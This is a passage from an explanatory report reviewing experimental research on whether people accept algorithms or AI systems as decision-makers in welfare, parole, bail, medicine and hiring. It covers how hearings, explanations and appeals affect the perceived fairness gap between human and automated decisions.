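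The fairness result is fragile. In the main analysis, it is significant only at the 10% level. When 134 people who had no choice of decider are added, the human advantage in fairness falls to 0.12 points and is no longer significant. The human advantage in satisfaction is slightly more robust.

The decision itself mattered much more than whether a human or an algorithm made it. People who lost tokens overall rated the decision 0.9 points less fair. The largest drop, about 1.4 points, was for decisions that followed no recognisable principle, such as sharing out one person's earnings from effort while letting the other keep winnings from luck. The drop was no larger for the algorithm than for the human, but 13% of the algorithm's decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3% of the humans', because the algorithm decided about each kind of token separately. That difference alone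 would lower the algorithm's average fairness rating by about 0.14 points, more than half the size of the gap that remained after adjustment.

According to the article's abstract, material interest and fairness ideals mainly drove the ratings. In the main analysis, however, a decision's distance from what the participant personally thought fair had no significant effect on its fairness rating. Participants seem to have accepted principles they did not share, as long as the decider followed one.

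Participants' choices and ratings could diverge because they were based on different things. Participants chose between descriptions of a single stranger and a method built on the views of hundreds of people, but their ratings were reactions to an actual division of their money. Some may have chosen the algorithm mainly because it drew on many people's views, rather than because it was a machine. Chugunova and Luhan acknowledge that people might have worried about one individual's odd ideas, although participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choice.

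### Working for an algorithm

If people dislike machines because they are unfamiliar, working under one might reduce that dislike, and being turned down by one might increase it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested both possibilities in an experiment with more than 1,500 American workers, summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). They ran it on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in early 2023, when only 15% of participants were familiar with ChatGPT.

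The first of three surveys asked workers how much they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for public decisions, including parole, food stamps, visas and where to send police patrols. Most opposed it, especially when the decision would punish someone. They were more open to algorithms that gave help, particularly to groups rather than individuals.

Three days later, the workers learned which of two follow-up jobs they had got. One paid $1, and the other paid $3 and supposedly needed someone good at seeing the bigger picture. Half read that an algorithm had assessed them, and half that a named member of the human resources team had. The job assignment was actually random, and everyone did the same work, judging the tone of eight short expert comments. Some workers read comments that were mostly favourable to AI, others read mostly unfavourable ones, and the rest read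 comments about fashion. Four to seven days after the job, an apparently different employer asked them again about AI in public policy.

Having an algorithm as a boss did not change the workers' views. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on the scale of support, and none were significant, whether or not the worker had got the better job. Most workers under the algorithm (73%) correctly identified it afterwards as their boss. But they were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort than workers who thought a human had chosen them.

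Reading favourable comments about AI did raise their support, by about 0.044 on the same scale, several times the largest estimated effect of having an algorithmic boss. Initially sceptical workers also became more supportive. For decisions about where to step up enforcement against illegal building, favourable comments increased the share in support by 12 percentage points and unfavourable ones reduced it by 8.

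In Kaiser and colleagues' surveys, people with good experiences of algorithms were more willing to let one decide. That could be because people who already like algorithms use them more and remember the experience more fondly. Margalit and Raviv assigned the experience at random and found no such effect. But the experience was mild, with $2 at stake in a job that took about eight minutes. A claimant who loses a benefit because of an algorithm might react differently, and might connect the experience with government more readily than someone sorting comments for a private company.

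Workers could also comment on their assignment, and most of those who did had missed out on the better job. Some complained that the algorithm did not know them and could not tell how they would perform. Workers assessed by "Danielle" or "Daniel" made much the same complaint about that person, and some asked what the decision was based on. In both cases, workers were objecting to being rejected without reasons.

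### Is there a fixed dislike of machines?

On average, the participants in these studies did not prefer a human for every task, did not choose one when their own money depended on it, and changed their minds after reading a few comments about AI. This behavior is inconsistent with a fixed dislike of machines. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and likewise concluded that neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general liking for them fits the evidence. People sometimes avoid AI that would help them, and at other times rely too much on systems that work badly.

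Averages can still obscure a minority who firmly prefer a human decision-maker. In Hamburg, 36% of choices went to the human, and some of the people who made those choices may have wanted a human whatever the alternative offered.

The Hamburg experiment also removed most of the usual reasons to prefer a human decider. The person dividing the money heard no arguments, gave no reasons, faced no appeal and received a flat €10 whatever they decided. Both deciders were equally unaccountable, and most participants chose the machine. One might expect this if people usually prefer humans because they associate them with better procedures, but the result is only suggestive, because Chugunova and Luhan did not vary accountability and the algorithm had the added attraction of reflecting hundreds of opinions. Participants later favoured human decisions by a quarter of a point, which more plausibly reflects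 an agent objection, though a small one, because neither decider offered more procedure than the other.

An agent objection could also apply to some decisions and not others. Someone might let software divide a few euros but still believe that only a human should decide whether a prisoner goes free. Margalit and Raviv's results are consistent with this. Parole was among the uses of AI that workers supported least, and the expert comments barely changed their views on it. But the favourable comments that workers most often found convincing were about accuracy and workplace safety. Those comments would have done little to reassure a worker who worried that a prisoner could not argue with the algorithm or make anyone answer for its mistakes.

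## What do people think a machine lacks?

Bigman and Gray (2018), like Margalit and Raviv, asked people about parole in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Their participants' preference for humans was almost eight times as large as the average in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis. People who feel this strongly may think that a machine lacks something no hearing or appeal could supply. Psychologists have suggested that it lacks a mind, attention to the individual, or a morality that goes beyond adding up consequences. Any of these could explain an agent objection. But if the missing thing is an ability that a machine could acquire, the objection should end once people believe the machine has it.

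### A mind that can think and feel

Research on mind perception examines how much of a mind people believe someone or something has. Bigman and Gray used two dimensions. "Agency" is the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and "experience" is the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain. (This sense of agency is unrelated to the term "agent objection".) People tend to think machines have some agency and almost no experience.

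In the parole experiment, 240 people in the United States and Canada rated how permissible it was for one of two deciders to make parole decisions. Half read about CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use, and half about a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. Everyone read that parole depends on factors such as the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony. On a five-point scale, the committee averaged 3.42 and CompNet 1.80, a difference of 1.61 standard deviations. The committee also scored higher on thinking (3.88 against 2.73) and much higher on feeling (3.70 against 1.20). The journal received the paper in March 2018, so participants were picturing a machine from well before ChatGPT.

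However, the committee had several members, relevant expertise and a link to the community, while CompNet had none of these, so the gap could reflect those differences as well as any agent objection. Another of their experiments, with 214 participants, matched the deciders better. A doctor or a computer system had to decide whether a badly injured child should have an operation that could prevent paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him. The decider chose to operate and the child recovered. Participants still rated the doctor as the more permissible decider, but the difference was 0.62 standard deviations.

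Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each gap was associated with people's ratings of the decider's mind. The table shows their coefficients converted to points on the five-point scale, with small discrepancies from rounding.

| Scenario | Human's lead | Linked to thinking | Linked to feeling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
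| Surgery, child dies | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 |
| Drone strike, good or bad result | 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.30 |

A negative remainder means the two ratings more than accounted for the gap. But neither negative remainder differs significantly from zero, and neither does the 0.36 for feeling in the last row.

For parole, thinking accounted for about half of the gap and feeling for about a tenth, although the remorse and the victims' testimony might seem to make feeling matter most. Feeling had the larger share only in the second and third rows, where the scenario described the human as compassionate and the computer as totally lacking compassion. When Bigman and Gray repeated an earlier drone experiment without those descriptions, the share linked to feeling fell from about two-thirds to about half.

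These are correlations between people's answers, with the usual weaknesses of mediation analysis. Other ratings can also account for a gap statistically, as perceived accuracy and thoroughness do in Chen and colleagues' court scenarios. Bigman and Gray ran a more direct test, in which 240 people heard a recording of the surgery computer. Some heard a flat voice say that it had no emotions, and others heard an expressive voice say that it did. The expressive voice raised ratings of feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not statistically significant. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine that seems to feel is also unnerving, and that this cancelled out the benefit. Few people may have believed the recording, since 1.95 is still a very low score. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would reject a machine they believed could feel.

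The thinking part of the objection concerns abilities that a machine can demonstrate. The scale included planning, foresight and communicating with others, and someone who uses AI systems in 2026 would probably rate those systems higher than CompNet. Feeling is harder to demonstrate to a sceptic. People might want a judge with feelings for two reasons. They may think that such a judge is better at recognising sincere remorse, in which case a machine that recognised it equally well should satisfy them. Or they may think that nobody should send a person to prison without being able to imagine what prison is like. The second reason would be an agent objection, but we can't tell from the ratings which reason people had.

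Most people were also willing to accept a decision-maker without a human mind if it got better results. Another 201 people chose whether a doctor or a computer should make the surgery decision. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer, but when the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did.

### Autonomy and sentience

An ordinary computer seems to lack both independence and feelings, so comparing it with a human can't show which of these matters. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues varied the two separately in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026). Their participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In some versions Corion was autonomous, meaning it set its own goals and acted independently. In others it was sentient, meaning it could sense and feel.

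The first two experiments, with about 250 Americans each, varied either Corion's autonomy or its sentience, and participants tended to infer one from the other. Describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its sentience by about 30 points out of 100, and describing it as sentient raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37. This is the problem of information equivalence again, so the last two experiments specified both properties, describing Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The larger of these had 1,451 participants and took place after ChatGPT's release.

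In that experiment, sentience had a much stronger effect than autonomy on how much of a mind people thought Corion had. Each made people more inclined to think that AI systems deserve moral consideration. Only autonomy made AI in general seem more harmful, and it explained just 0.3% of the variation in those ratings. Neither changed support for banning advanced AI.

Pauketat and colleagues' results bear on AI authority only indirectly, because they did not ask whether Corion should decide anything about anyone. The results suggest that making a machine seem more like a person could have mixed effects. Feelings might make people worry about how the machine is treated without persuading them that it should judge others. Independence, which people generally want in a judge, might make the machine slightly more threatening. But Corion's independence was odd. In one example, it dropped its calculations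 to read about wind and heat. People would also worry about a human benefits officer who did that, so the reaction to autonomy may have little to do with Corion being a machine.

### Attention to the individual

In medicine, people often doubt that an AI provider can take account of their particular characteristics and circumstances as well as a human can. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) called this concern "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. People in their experiments were less likely to use healthcare from an AI provider and would pay less for it.

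Several results point to uniqueness neglect as a cause. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI system's care as personalised, meaning based on the patient's unique attributes, according to NYU Stern's summary. It also disappeared when the care was for someone else. People apparently saw themselves as exceptions but were content for a machine to treat others as typical cases. If the same is true of official decisions, it could help explain why the welfare claimants in Dong and colleagues' surveys were less willing than others to accept AI.

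If people stop resisting the care once it is called personalised, they were objecting because they thought a machine couldn't tailor care to them, not because it wasn't human. Greater accuracy alone would probably not remove their resistance, given Qin and colleagues' results for tasks that people think need individual attention.

Critics reanalysed Longoni and colleagues' data and found that people clearly preferred the AI provider when they knew it performed better than the human. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020) that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. In their view, people weigh their reluctance against other factors, such as cost and performance. Both sides therefore agree that the resistance has limits.

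The case for individual attention is less straightforward in a benefits office than in a clinic. Patients can all receive different treatment without anyone being wronged, but claimants usually want officials to apply the same rules to everyone as well as notice their individual circumstances. Human officials can also overlook those circumstances, as Robodebt's officers did when they averaged incomes by hand. Some workers in Margalit and Raviv's study complained that their circumstances had been overlooked, whether a person or an algorithm had assessed them.

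### Weighing only consequences

People may also think that machines reason about moral questions in the wrong way. Consequentialism is the theory that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Many people disagree with it in practice, because they think some acts, such as trading lives for money, are wrong even when the overall result is good. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, argue that people expect algorithms to be consequentialist, because they expect them to pick a measurable outcome and do whatever maximises it. Dietvorst and Bartels completed their experiments by mid-2021.

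In the first, 707 Americans read about one of seven decisions that a health insurer makes, such as whether to cover a prescription or whom to send advertisements. They rated an algorithm 0.83 points more likely than a human employee, on a five-point scale, to decide by maximising, and the difference was similar for all seven decisions. Another 706 people said how likely they would be to change insurers if an algorithm took over the decision. They were most likely to say they would leave over prescriptions and least likely over advertisements. The less acceptable they found maximising for a decision, the more likely they were to say they would leave.

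In a later experiment, Dietvorst and Bartels told about 400 people that a human and an algorithm were equally accurate, then asked them to rate how important each decision was and how far it involved right and wrong. The moral ratings predicted a preference for the human better than the importance ratings did. This comparison is useful because prescriptions also matter more than advertisements, so people might just want humans to make important decisions.

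Their last experiment comes close to the crossed design that can separate the two objections. Participants read that either a new employee or an algorithm would decide which prescriptions to cover. Some also read that the insurer would train the employee or algorithm to maximise measurable outcomes, using only costs and benefits derived from data. The table gives the average intention to change insurers, on a five-point scale, among the 1,500 people who passed the comprehension checks.

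| Decider | Nothing about maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |
| Gap | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Training raised the figure by 0.56 for the human but only 0.17 for the algorithm, presumably because most people had already assumed that the algorithm would maximise. This reduced the gap by about half. That half reflects an objection to the rule, which the insurer could satisfy by changing the rule. The objection doesn't depend on the decision-maker being a machine, because people also disliked a human who decided this way. Accountability wouldn't remove it either, since the insurer could give full reasons, hear appeals and still apply the same rule.

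The remaining 0.42 could be an agent objection, but Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people may expect a human to consider moral rules even after being trained to maximise. If so, people still expected the human and the algorithm to decide differently. An algorithm that refuses to break certain moral rules whatever the benefit would test this, but the experiment did not include one. The setting may also have affected the results, because customers who read that an insurer wants to maximise "concrete measures of outcomes" could easily take this to mean profit. They might not assume the same about a welfare department.

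### Checking rules and making moral decisions

In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) compared two roles for AI. One is moral compliance, which means upholding moral rules that someone else has already set, as a chatbot does when it refuses a request that breaks a rule. The other is moral decision-making, in which the AI has to work out what is right.

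In four experiments, participants read about a company that had appointed either an AI system or a human to check that it met ethical standards. They also read that there was an incentive to behave unethically, usually because executives' pay depended on profits. In all four, people thought better of the company when the AI system did the checking. The difference was largest for a bank, which 299 people rated at 5.24 out of 7 with the AI system and 4.21 with the human, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. They also suspected the AI system of ulterior motives less than they suspected the human.

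The researchers tried to confirm that explanation with another 601 participants, telling some of them that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money before ethics. If suspicion about motives explained the AI system's advantage, this information should have removed the advantage. Instead, willingness to buy from the company fell by about 1.3 points for both checkers and remained about 0.3 points higher for the AI system. But participants still suspected the human more, so the researchers had not made the two seem equally selfish, and the test is weak evidence about whether suspicion explains the advantage.

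In a fifth experiment, which compared the two roles directly, 302 Americans judged whether "Evalu8", an AI system, or a human called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. On a scale from 0 (favouring the human) to 100 (favouring the AI system), the average was 46.89 when the company had already adopted outside standards and 34.47 when the job was to decide what the standards should be. This shows that people object less to a machine when the rules already exist. It does not show that they prefer one for checking compliance, because 46.89 is close enough to 50 that they may have had no preference either way.

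Changing only the machine's role made a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. Someone who rejected machines as such would have no reason to distinguish between the roles. When participants explained their answers, 52% of the decision-making group mentioned morality needing human emotion or judgement, compared with 33% of the compliance group. The AI system's lack of selfish motives came up in 18% of answers about decision-making and 35% of answers about compliance.

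A machine without motives has nothing to lose, which is a drawback in a position of authority. People who like an AI system because it can't be bribed may be praising the same quality that makes others doubt it could ever answer for a decision. An impartial checker can also apply bad rules. Robodebt's software had no ulterior motives, but its formula was unlawful.

### The human black box

All these comparisons depend on what people believe about humans as well as machines. People often call algorithms black boxes because nobody can see how they reach a decision, which is also true of human judges. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers.

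In one experiment, 400 Americans rated how well they understood how a judge or an algorithm assesses whether a prisoner will reoffend. They then had to explain the process step by step, marking anything they did not know, and rate their understanding again. Among those who had read that ordinary people are good at such assessments, average understanding on a seven-point scale started at 4.64 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. After they tried to explain the process, the ratings fell to 3.26 and 3.23, and their apparent advantage in understanding the judge disappeared.

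Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another human makes it in much the same way. Two results support this. Participants who had read that ordinary people are bad at predicting reoffending did not claim to understand a judge better than an algorithm. In an experiment about diagnosing arthritis from scans, participants claimed to understand a radiologist better than an algorithm, but not if they had first written about how they differed from a radiologist.

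In a further experiment on trust, 300 participants imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had watched their video interview and rejected them for a job. They trusted the recruiter's decision more, by 4.05 to 2.88 on a seven-point scale. Another group first wrote about how they differed from a recruiter, which lowered their trust in the recruiter to 3.63 and closed a little over a third of the gap. A mediation analysis also linked a little over a third of the gap to people's sense of understanding. Some of the preference for the human therefore probably rested on an illusion of understanding, but most of it remained after the writing task. The task could also have lowered trust simply by making the recruiter seem more distant.

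*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports a similar finding in healthcare from five experiments with 2,699 people. Participants resisted medical AI both because they found algorithms hard to understand and because they wrongly believed that human medical decisions were easy to understand.

This kind of illusion can make an agent objection look like an accountability objection. In three more experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues, with about 200 people each, participants demanded more explanation from an algorithm than from a human in sentencing (5.79 against 5.17 on a seven-point scale), hiring (5.66 against 4.73) and medical imaging (5.77 against 5.43). They were more willing to excuse a human who gave no reasons, so someone who rejects an algorithm for giving none may not be objecting only to a lack of accountability.

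Bonezzi and colleagues argue that holding algorithms to higher standards of transparency than less accurate humans could harm society. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, replied that clear evidence of the algorithms' greater accuracy would do more to persuade a sceptical public. The double standard may also be reasonable, because the sentencing scenario did not say whether the judge would give reasons, and participants may have assumed that judges normally do. Even so, demand for explanation was high for both the judge and the algorithm, at more than 5 out of 7. A defendant may believe she understands how judges think without knowing why she received a particular sentence.

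## Do a hearing and reasons make a machine's decision seem fair?

People in the experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues wanted explanations from judges as well as from algorithms. An explanation might therefore make an algorithm's decision seem fairer but still less fair than a judge's, because it would improve the judge's decision in people's eyes just as much. The same could be true of a hearing. Chen and colleagues ran two American experiments that separately varied the decider, the hearing and the clarity of the decision. A later German experiment varied the reasons given in official letters.

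### The cases of John Smith

For the first American experiment, in September 2020, Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 people to match the population on age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one of three stories about John Smith, a 25-year-old, and in every story the decision went against him. In the first, he asked for a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In the second, he asked for bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he had robbed a bank, the teller had died of a heart attack, and he received the maximum sentence for manslaughter, fifteen years.

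Either a human or an algorithm decided the case, with or without a hearing. In hearings with an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm could use the hearing to assess his credibility and emotions. Participants in the no-hearing versions read that he had no chance to present his case. They also read that hearings take place only sometimes, which gave them less reason to think the court was careless if it didn't hold one.

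The researchers also varied interpretability, meaning whether anyone could work out how the decider reached the result. In the interpretable version, the reasoning followed a flowchart, so John could see how much each factor mattered and how changing one would affect the decision. In the other, the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe simply. Neither version gave John reasons in the ordinary sense, because participants never learned which factor had counted against him.

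There were 24 versions, which combined three stories with three features that each took two values. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair.

### What the algorithm cost and what a hearing added

In the first experiment, having an algorithm decide lowered the average fairness rating by 0.47 points. A hearing raised it by 0.30 and interpretability by 0.31.

The human-AI fairness gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. These differences were not significant, which Chen and colleagues found striking because they had thought people might mind an algorithm more when the stakes were high and the decision called for moral judgement. But the sample was too small to rule that out. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the sentencing and refund gaps runs from the sentencing gap being 0.65 points larger to its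 being 0.25 points smaller.

The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. Chen and colleagues chose that number to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction between the hearing and the decider, for which the first experiment had given tentative evidence. This time, having an algorithm decide lowered perceived fairness by 0.578 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.287 and interpretability by 0.295. That drop was about a third of a standard deviation, far smaller than the 1.61 that Bigman and Gray found when they compared a supercomputer with a committee of parole experts.

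Average ratings from the second experiment, worked out from its regression estimates, show what happened to the gap.

| What participants read | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning too complex to describe | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning anyone can follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

A hearing and interpretability each made the algorithm seem fairer, but neither narrowed the gap between the algorithm and the human. A hearing added 0.13 points less for the algorithm than for the human, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 less to 0.07 more. To close the gap, it would have had to add about half a point more for the algorithm than for the human. The experiment was therefore large enough to rule out all but a slight narrowing. The result for interpretability is similar, with an interval from 0.28 less to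 0.12 more.

A hearing before a machine may add slightly less to perceived fairness than one before a human. In the first experiment, a hearing added 0.47 points for the human and 0.13 for the algorithm, and in the second, 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference is significant on its own. Chen and colleagues did not pool the experiments, but weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a difference of 0.17 points, with an interval from almost exactly zero to 0.35. Such a difference would fit Tyler and Lind's view that people value a hearing partly as a sign of respect.

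Still, participants saw some value in a hearing before an algorithm. The experiment may understate that value, because about a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing.

### Offsetting the gap

Chen and colleagues propose "algorithmic offsetting", which means giving an AI procedure safeguards that the human procedure lacks. The second experiment's average effects show how this works. Take as the baseline a human who holds no hearing and whose reasoning nobody can follow. An algorithm that offers both safeguards then scores

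−0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 = +0.004,

which is practically level with the human. When Chen and colleagues compared the actual ratings for these two versions, they found no significant difference either.

But a human who also offers both safeguards scores 0.287 + 0.295 = 0.582 points above the baseline, so the algorithm is again 0.578 points behind. These figures use the average effect of each safeguard. Accounting for the safeguards' smaller benefit to the algorithm widens the gap to nearly 0.7 points, assuming that a hearing and interpretability do not affect each other's value.

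Chen and colleagues point out that many human decisions come without a hearing or a clear explanation, and that an AI system may provide these more cheaply. On these figures, an agency whose staff decide cases on paper and never explain themselves could switch to an algorithm with both safeguards without making its procedure seem less fair. If the agency could afford to add the same safeguards to its human decisions, though, people would rate those as fairer still.

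A hearing can make up for the use of an algorithm even if people still object to the algorithm, just as a discount can persuade people to buy a brand they like less without making them like it any better.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human judges have no "irreducible" advantage in perceived fairness. Comparing a human and an algorithm with the same safeguards does not support that conclusion, because neither safeguard reduced the human's advantage. Their stronger argument is that people preferred the human for reasons that better technology could remove.

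### Why the algorithm seemed less fair

After rating fairness in the second experiment, participants rated whether the decider had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, how often its decisions were correct, and whether John would have felt he had a good chance to make his case. Chen and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fairness gap each belief accounted for.

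| Belief | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Understanding | 12.0% |
| Voice | 2.0% |

They infer that the gap has more to do with "hard" factors such as accuracy than with distinctively human ones such as empathy. If so, people might stop preferring human judges once they believed that algorithms were at least as accurate and thorough. The four shares together leave about 29% of the gap unexplained.

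These shares depend on the usual assumption of mediation analysis, that nothing unmeasured affects both sets of answers. Chen and colleagues adjusted for one obvious candidate, trust in legal authorities, but acknowledge that the assumption is strong. Another problem is that participants rated fairness first, so someone who had just called the procedure unfair may have given the algorithm a lower accuracy rating to be consistent.

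A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.287 points, so participants cared whether John could speak. Voice explains only 2% of the gap because the experimenters gave him the same chance to speak whoever decided. It might explain much more in a survey that does not mention a hearing.

Accuracy was also supposed to be equal. Participants read that the judge or the algorithm could predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend "to a very high degree of accuracy". Perceived accuracy still accounted for some of the gap, so participants evidently either did not fully believe the description or took "very high" to mean something better for an experienced judge than for an algorithm.

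The 0.578-point gap therefore can't all count as an agent objection, because some participants thought the algorithm would make more mistakes. If the mediation estimate is right, about 0.42 points would remain among people who thought the two equally accurate. Some of that remainder would reflect doubts about thoroughness, which an AI system could also overcome.

### Reasons in a refusal letter

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested what happens when people get reasons for a decision. They surveyed 4,250 people who matched the German population on age, gender and education. They must have run the survey between 2022, when a character in one scenario arrived in Germany, and May 2024, when the paper came out.

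Each participant read three scenarios, all of which ended in a refusal. An Afghan asylum seeker in a Cologne reception centre asked to move to Hamburg, where his sister lived. A mother wanted a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance. A business psychology graduate applied for a master's degree in psychology.

Half the participants saw letters signed by an official called Meyer. The other half saw unsigned letters with a notice that the decision was fully automated, with no human involvement. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave:

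- **No reason.** The applicant learned only the result.
- **Placebo.** The decision followed the applicable regulations, with no indication of what those were.
- **General rule.** For the asylum seeker, family reunification covered only spouses and children under 18.
- **Counterfactual reason.** The letter gave the rule and added that he would have got the transfer if his wife or child had lived in Hamburg.
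- **Causal reason.** The letter gave the rule and added that no relative of the right kind lived there.

Participants rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings into a score from 1 to 7. The table gives their estimates, pooled over the three scenarios.

| Reason given | Added to official's score | Added to automated score | Gap left |
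|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Placebo | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

Without reasons, the gap was almost the same as in Chen and colleagues' second experiment. Reasons about the applicant's own case raised the automated decision's score by about twice that amount and closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. An automated letter with a causal reason scored about 0.3 points higher than a letter from Meyer that gave only the general rule. Whether the reason was causal or counterfactual made no significant difference overall. This could matter in practice because, with some complex AI systems, it is easier to show what would have changed a decision than what caused it.

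It is less certain how far the gap narrowed. For causal reasons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the gap to all of it. The remaining gap with a causal reason also varied by scenario: it was 0.06 points for the university place, 0.18 for the asylum seeker and 0.26 for daycare. Only the daycare gap was statistically significant. Henning and Langenbach describe the other two as effectively closed, but the reported significance levels suggest that the data are compatible with gaps of about 0.3 points for the university place and 0.4 for the asylum seeker.

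The remaining difference may have had causes other than an objection to the decision-maker not being human. Meyer's signature gave the applicant a named person to hold responsible, which the automated letter did not. The notice that no human was involved may also have made participants think more about automation than they otherwise would have.

### Why reasons narrowed the gap in Germany

Telling Chen and colleagues' participants that anyone could follow the algorithm's reasoning did not narrow the gap. One difference is that the German letters showed that the system had considered something about the applicant, such as where his relatives lived. People often doubt that a machine will do this, as Longoni and colleagues found with medical AI, but may assume that an official has read the file. They would then learn more about the machine than about Meyer from an individual reason, which would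 explain why giving one helped the machine more.

On this account, people objected more to the machine partly because they assumed it had looked at the case less carefully than the human had. Once a letter addressed that assumption, they objected to the machine much less.

The German reasons were also easy to check. The psychology graduate had 8 credits in a required subject and needed 10, so anyone who read the letter could see that the refusal followed the rule. The letter may have worked by showing that the decision was correct. There is no similar way to check a prediction that John would flee. Henning and Langenbach leave open whether their results would hold for decisions that are more contested or require discretion. But ease of checking can't be the full explanation, because a lack of daycare places is an equally simple reason and the gap there remained larger.

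Wang and colleagues' 2026 hiring experiment produced a result closer to the American one. Job seekers were told explicitly whether each system came with a "meaningful explanation." An explanation raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.128, less than half the 0.272 increase from involving a human. Explanations did not help AI-only systems more than systems that involved a human. The increase was slightly larger when a human was involved, although this difference was not significant in a logit model.

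Job seekers also valued an explanation about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. That suggests they wanted explanations for more than catching mistakes. But they only saw "meaningful explanation" listed in a table, not an actual explanation. A letter that addresses someone's own case may reassure people about a machine more than a general promise to explain.

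### How the two objections fared

These ratings fit a mixture of the two objections, plus some doubt about the machine's performance. Chen and colleagues' participants rated the human 0.65 points higher even when both deciders held a hearing, which does not fit an objection based only on accountability. Hearings and reasons also raised ratings for both humans and machines, so the ratings do not fit the view that people object only because the decider is a machine.

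The size of the agent objection is harder to estimate. The American gap includes disbelief in the algorithm's accuracy, and the smaller German gap may include the value of having Meyer's name on the letter. Either gap could also understate the objection if participants credited the machine with something like impartiality, which would have offset some of their dislike.

In the bail experiment, each safeguard had about half the effect of having a human decide. In the German experiment, giving an individual reason had a larger effect than having a human decide without giving one. Participants in both experiments read about someone else's refusal, and an applicant who needed the daycare place might care less about how well the letter explained the refusal. Neither experiment included a human who could overrule the machine. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues later tested this in *Mitigating the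 judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026).

### Reasons that explain nothing

The placebo letters contained only what an applicant could have guessed, yet they raised the scores of both deciders. In the university scenario, Meyer's placebo letter scored higher than his letter stating the actual admission rule, and about as high as his letters with individual reasons. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the long admission rule may have overloaded readers.

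In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested whether people trust an algorithm's decision more when it is explained, using the cases of a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and found that they do. A 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues, listed by FORRT under the same title, also found that explanations increased trust. But *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), which reports two experiments, raises the possibility that people respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

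The German results suggest that the content of an explanation also matters. Individual reasons raised scores two to four times as much as the placebo did, and the placebo did not narrow the gap. However, participants could not know whether an individual reason was true. Chen and colleagues warn that a government could exploit this by holding long hearings that never change the result, or by giving soothing but false explanations.

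Suppose Robodebt had sent the student who worked for half the year a letter stating that they had earned A$500 a fortnight in fortnights when they reported no income. A bystander might well have rated the decision fairer because the letter gave a specific reason, even though the debt was false. The student would have known at once that they had earned nothing in those fortnights, and could have used the letter to challenge the debt.

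## Does a right to appeal change people's minds?

A specific letter would have helped the student with the false debt only if someone had been required to consider the student's challenge. A right to appeal is the most obvious response to the objection that AI is unaccountable, but studies disagree about whether it changes people's minds. In a study of bank loans, a right to appeal clearly made an automated procedure seem fairer. In a study of welfare benefits, telling people about a right to appeal did not measurably change whether they wanted an AI system or a public servant to decide.

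### An appeal against a refused loan

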